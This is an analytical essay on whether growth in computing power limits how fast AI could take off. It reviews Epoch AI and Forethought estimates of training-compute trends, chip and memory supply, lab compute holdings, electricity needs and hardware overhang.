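# Compute growth as a limit on AI takeoff speed

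## The argument that compute limits how fast AI can take off

Today's AI runs on very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" means the computing work those chips do and, more loosely, the chips themselves, together with their data centres and electricity. Since 2020, the compute used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a statistics page from the research institute Epoch AI.

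Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing people in general. People who expect a fast takeoff mostly have in mind a feedback loop in which AI systems learn to do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do the research better still. The statistician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take a year and a half to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

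The compute-limited case is the view that a shortage of compute would slow a takeoff driven by AI itself. AI researchers, however good, still need compute to run experiments and train models. Adding compute requires more chip factories, power and money, which nobody can put in place in a few weeks. On this view, the takeoff would be slow enough for people to see what was happening and respond.

The argument is easy to state and surprisingly hard to assess, partly because "compute" covers several quantities and "limit" covers several more.

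### What the chips do

Training compute is the total computation that goes into training one model. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Four numbers determine it:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × time

Training runs use well below the full rated speed of their chips because the chips spend much of a run waiting for data. An NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 such chips would do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Doubling the number of chips, their rated speed, the share of that speed used or the length of the run would double the total. Epoch AI notes that the growth in training compute since 2020 has come from more chips, longer runs and better chips.

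Research compute goes into experiments and trial runs rather than the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Inference compute goes into running models after training, for customers or, increasingly, as workers inside the AI company.

All these uses draw on one pool of chips, the company's compute stock. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading lab that, at full speed, puts half of its compute into research on making AI more capable and 5% into safety. Automated researchers increase the competition for chips, because a chip running an AI researcher can't run that researcher's experiment at the same time.

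### Converting growth rates

Writers in this debate give compute growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months. Fivefold yearly growth is therefore 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, which is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every nine months.

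Growth in effective compute is easiest to track in orders of magnitude, because they add where factors multiply. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability and rises as researchers find better methods. A lab with ten times the chips and methods ten times as efficient has gained two orders of magnitude of effective compute, but it only had to buy chips for one of them.

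### Three different limits

The mildest version of the claim that "compute is limited" is that compute keeps growing but more slowly, for example by 2.5 times a year instead of five.

A fixed stock of chips is a harsher limit because no new chips arrive at all. Research still continues, since the existing chips do the same amount of work every month. Developers can also keep increasing the size of the largest training run for a while by moving chips from other uses. Most theoretical arguments about a software intelligence explosion (accelerating progress from AI improving AI software, with no growth in compute) assume a fixed stock because this isolates what software can do alone, although hardly anyone expects the stock to stop growing entirely.

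The final upper bound is the most computation that physics and available energy would ever allow, and it is a long way off. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the remaining room very roughly at six orders of magnitude from better chip technology and another five from making more chips with energy available on Earth. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, using up those eleven would take almost 16 years. This bound limits how far a takeoff could eventually go, but it offers little reassurance about a takeoff that lasts eighteen months.

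### What a slowdown would do: an illustration

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year whatever happens to compute. The figures below are illustrative and follow from that assumption by arithmetic.

| Growth in compute | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Pace compared with the first row | Time to a thousandfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5× a year | 15× a year | 1.18 | 100% | 2.6 years |
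| 2.5× a year | 7.5× a year | 0.88 | 74% | 3.4 years |
| none | 3× a year | 0.48 | 41% | 6.3 years |

The first row is close to recent experience. Fifteenfold growth is a doubling about every three months, which is also the recent rate that Forethought gives for effective compute. Halving the yearly growth factor for compute costs only about a quarter of the pace, and stopping compute growth altogether still leaves about 40% of it. (The pace here is the pace of effective compute. How much ability each extra order of magnitude brings is another matter.)

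The figures in the lower rows hold only if efficiency keeps tripling even when compute grows more slowly, which is disputed. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow efficiency gains too. If those gains also fell to half their pace, measured in orders of magnitude, the bottom row would drop from 41% to about 20%. But large numbers of AI researchers could instead speed up efficiency gains. If compute stopped growing, they would have to speed them up about two and a half times to restore the original pace of progress. That speedup is not implausible, and much of the disagreement about takeoff is over whether it is achievable.

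### The four premises

Set out in full, the compute-limited case needs all of the following:

1. Compute growth cannot rise much above its recent rate, and will probably fall.
2. AI progress depends heavily on compute.
3. AI researchers cannot make up for scarce compute by being numerous, fast or clever.
4. The resulting delay is long enough for people to act.

The evidence for the claim about compute growth comes from records of past growth, engineering estimates of power and chip supply, and company finances. Time lags also matter. Forethought estimates that it takes about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into production, and years to build a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If those lags hold, most of the compute available during an eighteen-month takeoff would have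 been ordered before the takeoff began. AI therefore could not quickly raise the growth rate of compute, but a slowdown in new orders would also take time to lower it, because chips already on order would keep arriving.

The evidence that AI progress depends on compute comes mostly from statistical studies and experiments. These compare models trained with different amounts of compute, or try to separate the contribution of scale from that of better methods. Compute contributes to progress both through larger training runs and through the experiments that improve methods. These two effects are hard to distinguish in past data because both kinds of compute have grown together.

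Most of the argument concerns the claim about AI researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents the sceptic's case as an exchange with an optimist. The sceptic argues that machine learning is empirical, so progress requires experiments, and past a certain point more researchers don't help. An optimist might answer that a lab making perfect use of its experiments could at least sustain a very fast pace. The sceptic replies that ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last, so progress slows if compute is fixed.

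Forethought's main reply is that what research needs is experiments, and experiments get cheaper. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. A careful sceptic will say that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that efficiency does not add to those. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world can afford has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed as one would then expect. I find this a good answer to the narrow objection

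, though not to the broader one, because total research compute grew throughout those ten years and the record cannot show what would happen if that growth stopped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* calls the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Economic models of research, controlled experiments and observation inside AI companies are all relevant to that question.

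Evidence on the last premise comes from forecasts of takeoff length and from how fast governments and companies have acted in the past. Doubling an eighteen-month takeoff to three years might give an AI company plenty of time to change its safety rules but leave governments very little time to negotiate a treaty.

The argument weakens if compute growth holds steady. It fails entirely if AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, even if its supporters are right about chips and power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* states that if a software intelligence explosion is possible, hardware constraints are irrelevant to AI becoming very powerful very quickly.

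### Where the idea came from, and the opposite worry

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised a talk he gave with Carl Shulman that made an early version of this argument and also described when it would not hold. If the software for human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy, the first such AI arrives as soon as the hardware barely allows it, on about the largest machine its makers can afford. They have no spare computing power for more copies, so hardware growth determines how fast AI advances from there. If the software is hard, hardware keeps improving for years after it is good enough, and when somebody finally has the missing insight, there are enough machines to run many copies, or very fast ones, at once. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and expected a sharp takeoff to follow.

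Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued for a fast takeoff that needs no new chip factories. An AI would improve its own algorithms and use whatever computing power it already had or could rent at short notice. He reasoned from compound interest that an investment returning 1.001-fold in an hour is far better than one returning a hundredfold in a year, if the gains can be reinvested immediately. The hourly gain compounds to more than 6,000-fold over the year.

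Yudkowsky also considered an objection he had heard mostly from friends, that the first advanced AI might already use a large fraction of all available computing power and so be hard to speed up. This is close to today's case that compute limits takeoff. He replied that an AI with a lot of hardware and poor algorithms has more to gain from better algorithms. He concluded that deliberately building a slow AI on vast hardware to leave time to react might not slow overall growth, but said he was "generally uncertain about this point".

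The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied the terms for takeoff speeds: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom treated the speed of improvement as the effort going in divided by the difficulty of making progress. He thought hardware might present little difficulty, since a project could buy orders of magnitude more of it. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 6* objected that if hardware was so cheap and helpful, the project would probably be using a lot of it already. The objection looks stronger now, because the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count, and nobody can buy a thousand more like it.

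According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different definition in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones arrived. But under this definition, output could still double within a year soon afterward, so people who expect a slow takeoff can disagree about whether there would be time to respond.

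The term "overhang" has come to have several meanings. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software does. The post *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers for using several incompatible definitions, and suggests that the best candidate is a situation in which the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

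Chess shows that better software can get much more out of old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish, a modern chess program, running on a 1994 PC processor, plays as well as Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better algorithms were worth roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. But chess programs based on neural networks adapted less well to slow hardware, so current AI, which is built on neural networks, may not see a gain of the same size.

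The most important version of the worry now concerns deliberate slowdowns. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does, so a lab that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more compute than it would otherwise have had. The effect could be large. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, a finding that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites. At that rate, capacity would grow about elevenfold in two years. A long pause might slow this growth by reducing chip purchases, since companies buy chips expecting to have better models to sell.

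## How fast training compute has grown

In the best-known early measurement, OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. Later datasets that included more models gave much lower rates. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used most of its training compute to simulate those games. In 2024, Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master out of its preferred fit because these two systems alone make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

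In a summary reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) divided training runs going back to 1950 into three eras. Before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took off around 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months (about 1.5-fold growth a year), according to Human Progress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months*. It then doubled about every six months (fourfold growth a year). The last era began around 2015, when large organisations started training models far bigger than everyone else's, though compute for these models then grew more slowly than for the field as a whole.

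Epoch's 2024 update used three times as many estimates, and the growth rate it found depended heavily on which models it counted. A model counts as "notable" if it has a highly cited paper, a record result, historical importance or many users.

| Models counted | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
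| Ten largest, without the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year mostly because they were catching up with other fields. They started small in 2017 and reached the size of the largest systems in those fields around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3. Their growth then slowed to match that of the other systems. Epoch recommended summarizing the overall growth rate as four- to fivefold a year.

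Epoch also checked its estimate of four- to fivefold yearly growth against real models. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold yearly growth from there gives 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, and fivefold gives 8 × 10^25. Google's Gemini Ultra, unveiled that month, used an estimated 5 × 10^25. Gemini Ultra was already in the data Epoch used to fit the growth rate, however, so the match is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had data only from earlier models, which showed growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Those rates put the biggest training run of December 2023 between about 2 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a fifteenfold range.

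### The largest runs now

Epoch AI currently estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The estimate is based on the five largest models at any given time, whose compute has risen about 10,000-fold.

Grok 3, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Grok 4 followed that July with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it was still the largest known training run in September 2026. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would by then have used six or seven times as much compute as Grok 4.

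In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov (2026) estimates that the largest training run of 2026 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and probably produced Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The estimate covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows. If the estimate is roughly right, the compute used in the largest training run grew a little over 4,000-fold in the six years after GPT-3, or about fourfold a year. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so measuring from it probably understates growth somewhat.

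The largest training run may not produce the strongest model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that the big companies were spending a lot of compute on experiments to find better training recipes. A slowdown in the growth of the largest runs would therefore not by itself prove a shortage of compute, since companies may have found a better use for their chips.

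### How researchers estimate a training run

Training compute is easy to calculate when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure.

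When only the hardware is public, researchers estimate training compute from the chips and the length of the run, but they often have to guess what share of the chips' rated speed the run achieved. Epoch AI puts that share at 30–50% for large runs, so assuming 40% can make an estimate wrong by up to a third.

For many leading models neither set of details is public, so Epoch estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length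 before answering. Epoch does not use the method for them because the extra compute spent on each answer also raises their scores. Estimates based on test scores also can't be used as evidence that more training compute leads to higher scores, because they assume it does.

AI companies are disclosing less than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and lists training compute among the subjects companies are most opaque about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the database behind the trend, labels each estimate by confidence. Estimates with the highest confidence should be accurate to within a factor of 3, those in the middle category to within a factor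 of 10, and speculative ones to within a factor of 30.

Errors of that size have little effect on the long-run trend. If the latest estimate is three times too high or too low, a fivefold annual growth rate measured over six years could be anywhere from about 4.2-fold to 6-fold. Over two years, the range would be 2.9-fold to 8.7-fold. The fivefold figure is therefore reliable for 2020 to early 2025. Public data can't yet establish whether growth has slowed since then, and this later period matters most for the compute-limited case.

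### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI found that, since 2018, the number of chips in a large training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and the length of the run 1.53-fold. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Together the three multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, below the 4.2-fold that Epoch measured directly for the same period, because some models lack data on one or more of them. Developers may also be using each chip more efficiently, by perhaps 10% a year, but Epoch had data on this for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

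More and faster chips have raised the performance of the hardware used for a training run 2.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate in a separate dataset of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. So training compute has grown faster than hardware performance partly because developers have trained each model for longer. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their most economical length, about nine months, around 2027.

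Growth in training compute can also be divided into higher spending and more compute per dollar. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year while compute has risen fivefold, so each dollar has bought about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before. This fits Epoch AI's separate finding that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. On these figures, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth and more compute per dollar for about a fifth. If training budgets stopped rising, compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year, the same pace as before 2010.

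Performance per dollar has also improved unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. So a year or two of slow improvement is weak evidence that chips have stopped improving.

### The supply of chips

The supply of chips for this training has grown more slowly. The computing power sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. According to Epoch AI's sales table, the NVIDIA and Google chips sold in the last quarter of 2022 had the computing power of about 91,000 NVIDIA H100s. Those sold a year later had the power of about 534,000. By then, ChatGPT had come out and NVIDIA had begun shipping the H100 in bulk.

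The surge also explains why Epoch published two different growth rates for quarterly sales within a year. In January 2026 it gave 3.3-fold a year, which is the seven-month doubling, and in October it gave 2.5-fold. For the January figure, Epoch fitted one trend to all the data from 2022 onwards, so the exceptional growth of 2023 raised the rate. For the October figure, it measured growth from 2024. The newer rate is the better guide to the near future. It is also closer to the longer record in an older Epoch series, where the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

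After a surge in chip sales, the total stock of compute grows faster than quarterly sales for a while, because each quarter's new chips add a lot to the small stock that came before. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while new installations grew 2.7-fold. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock should gradually slow to the same rate. Over a two-year pause in AI development, the stock would then grow six- to ninefold, compared with elevenfold if it doubled every seven months.

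It is unclear whether supply is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some sign of a slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips, called Rubin, which had not appeared in its sales figures by July 2026. Other suppliers are quickly increasing their shipments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026. This was twice as much as in the second quarter, and a tenth of all the AI computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

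Raw computing power may also be the wrong measure for some purposes. Epoch finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing power grew 2.6-fold. In a takeoff where AI systems do the research, the number of agents that chips can run matters as well as raw computing power.

Computing capacity at the largest single site has grown faster than total supply. The record was 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, and is now 1.5 million, at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the record grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. This estimate is based on only ten past records. When Epoch reran the analysis a thousand times with realistic errors added, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Epoch doesn't expect a much larger site until late 2027, when two planned data centres should bring the record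 back to trend.

If Colossus 2 ran for 100 days at 40% of its rated speed, it could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. So the hardware exists for a training run that keeps up with the fivefold trend, though a company may choose not to use a whole site for one model.

### What the leading companies hold

A company can increase its training compute faster than world supply grows if it takes a larger share of that supply. The leading companies have been doing this, and they could still take more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five of them were using for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

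| Company or division | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The industry had sold around 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five had half. The rest served other AI developers, cloud customers and older uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

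OpenAI's growth is the best documented because it has published the power capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than that because its chips also improved. Epoch estimates that it grew about 17-fold over the two years, or fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

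Spending on compute has kept pace, rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Better chips would normally turn a threefold rise in spending into more than a fourfold rise in compute. But both companies rent most of their compute, and rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, so recent spending has probably bought less than that.

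### What the gap implies

If training compute grows fivefold a year and the supply of compute grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of supply doubles every year. Starting from a share s, the largest run would need the entire supply after log(1/s) / log(5/2.5) years. For example, a share of 5% would grow to 10% after one year, 80% after four, and 100% after a little over four. The result is quite sensitive to both growth rates, as the years below show for the same 5% starting share.

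| Growth in training compute | Supply grows 2.5× a year | Supply grows 3.3× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4× a year | 6.4 years | 15.6 years |
| 5× a year | 4.3 years | 7.2 years |
| 6× a year | 3.4 years | 5.0 years |

Real runs probably start from a lower share. If the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP run that Nesov describes took 100 days at 40% of rated speed, it used about 375,000 H100-equivalents. That is a little over 2% of the H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025, and starting from that share adds about a year to the central figure. Longer runs would also delay the limit, because they get more compute from the same chips. While runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year, the share of the world's chips that a run uses takes almost two years to double instead of one.

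No company can use every chip in the world for one model, so growth would have to slow well before then. A company's own stock of chips would limit it sooner. Those 375,000 H100-equivalents would be almost a third of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could at most have tripled the run by stopping all its other work. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tripling takes about eight months. After that, the company's training compute could grow only as fast as its whole stock. OpenAI's stock has grown about fourfold a year.

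Companies can sustain even fourfold annual growth only while there are chips elsewhere for them to take over. By Epoch's estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's scenario, their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, which would give them about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, they would have all of it in under three and a half years. Epoch concludes that the leading companies will have to slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

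Something similar may have happened already around 2018, when growth in the largest training runs slowed to about fourfold a year. One explanation Epoch offers, without much confidence, is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available. Developers could therefore scale up quickly until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

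The gap is good evidence that fivefold growth will end, most likely around the end of the decade if present trends continue. It is much weaker evidence about any particular takeoff before then. For example, an eighteen-month takeoff that began in 2027 would be over by the time the leading companies had used up the rest of the world's chips.

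## Physical limits: power, chips, data and training time

The supply of AI computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but it may not keep growing that fast. Making more chips requires more factories and more memory, and training models on them requires electricity, data, and links fast enough for the chips to work together. A shortage of any of these could slow training runs well before the leading developers have taken over the rest of the world's chips.

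Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) is the usual baseline for this question. It examines whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each constraint, Epoch estimated the supply in 2030, the share one developer could obtain, and the largest training run that share would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
| --- | --- |
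| Power at a single campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Data links between sites | 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Communication delay within a run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the first limit reached and chips the second. The largest runs in 2024 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of fourfold a year for six years would bring that to about 2 × 10^29, so the trend could just about continue over that period.

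If training compute grows fivefold a year from the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that Nesov estimates for the largest run of 2026, the largest run of 2030 would use 8 × 10^29 FLOP. Reaching Epoch's central figure of 2 × 10^29 would take growth of only 3.5-fold a year. So if Nesov's estimate is right, even Epoch's fairly optimistic figure implies a slowdown, although the ranges for power and chips are wide enough to allow the larger run.

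### Electricity

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but a data centre needs about 1,700 watts per chip, including networking, cooling and other equipment. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s, which took about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, and a switch from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit arithmetic to double that. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which would lower the power needed at any one time. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1, or 6 gigawatts.

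To see whether a company could get 6 gigawatts, Epoch started from the 40 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to 90 gigawatts by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would get 8 gigawatts. This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions because the 30 gigawatts is the difference between two larger numbers. If capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, AI would have almost twice as much. Epoch's range for a single run was therefore wide, from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

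Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and Epoch thought they could afford to. Connecting the plants to the grid takes longer. New power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a connection, transmission lines took about ten years to complete, and electrical transformers took up to two years to arrive. These delays are the main reason Epoch ranked power as the tightest limit.

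Waits for grid connections have not stopped the biggest projects so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Developers can avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, names off-grid gas and solar panels with batteries as quick options.

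The record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, faster than the record for power. Computing capacity per watt at these sites has therefore improved about 1.4-fold a year, compared with the 1.28-fold that Epoch assumed in 2024. This is encouraging for compute growth, but the estimate rests on two years of data from a handful of sites.

The assumption about longer runs has held up less well. If training runs stay the same length, the 6-gigawatt figure rises to 17. In the 2025 report, Epoch extrapolated directly from the 2.1-fold annual growth in power use for leading runs and projected about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch thought that anything beyond a few gigawatts might be too hard to organise in time.

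Several companies are building data centers on the scale of a gigawatt or more, and a gigawatt is about what a million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The largest site on Epoch AI's list in June 2026 was Meta's Hyperion, due to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. In 100 days at 40% of its rated speed, it could do 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is already within the range Epoch gave for a single campus in 2030. But two years of fivefold annual growth from Nesov's 2026 figure would require 3.3 × 10^28 FLOP. To reach that, a developer would need Hyperion for more than eight months, or two and a half sites of that size for 100 days.

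### Training across several sites

Training a model at several sites at once is easier than it sounds. Developers train the model on batches of text and update its parameters once per batch, so each site can process part of a batch and then exchange results with the others.

The distance between sites matters little. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking data centres across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that would be enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

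Moving enough data between sites is harder. A single network switch of the kind available in 2024 would need about five seconds per update for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would cap the training run at 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Companies can add more fibre and switches, which cost little compared with the chips, and Epoch's range for data links assumes that they do.

Google had trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre by 2023. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI expected the practice to spread, partly because developers now use models to generate much of their training data and can easily divide that work between sites. So developers are limited less by the power available at any one site than by the total they can obtain.

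### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines three scarce components: a logic die that does the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory that holds the data and feeds it to the logic quickly, and advanced packaging that joins the two through very dense wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and does most of the packaging for AI chips, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

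In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit growth in chip production to between 30% and 100% a year, and expected chips to get 44% faster each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power produced each year would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold. Growth since then, at 2.5-fold, is in the upper half of that range. Epoch estimated that by 2030 one developer could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents in a single training run. Its central estimate was 100 million, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

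The component in shortest supply has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later and about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI collected from industry analysts. TSMC had planned for growth of 60% a year and exceeded that in both years. The packaging shortage eased but did not end.

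High-bandwidth memory became the bottleneck in making AI chips. NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips, bought nearly all of the supply available in the second half of 2025. Newer chips also use more memory. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200, so the same supply is enough for about half as many chips. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

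*The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that buyers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year for memory shortages (Roach, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*, 2026).

SK Hynix profits when customers believe that memory will stay scarce, so its forecast for 2030 deserves some suspicion. Investors seem to have doubts too, as its shares lost half their value between mid-year and late October on fears that AI spending would slow. The bookings are better evidence because customers have committed to them. Major customers have also reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the shortage to pass in a few months.

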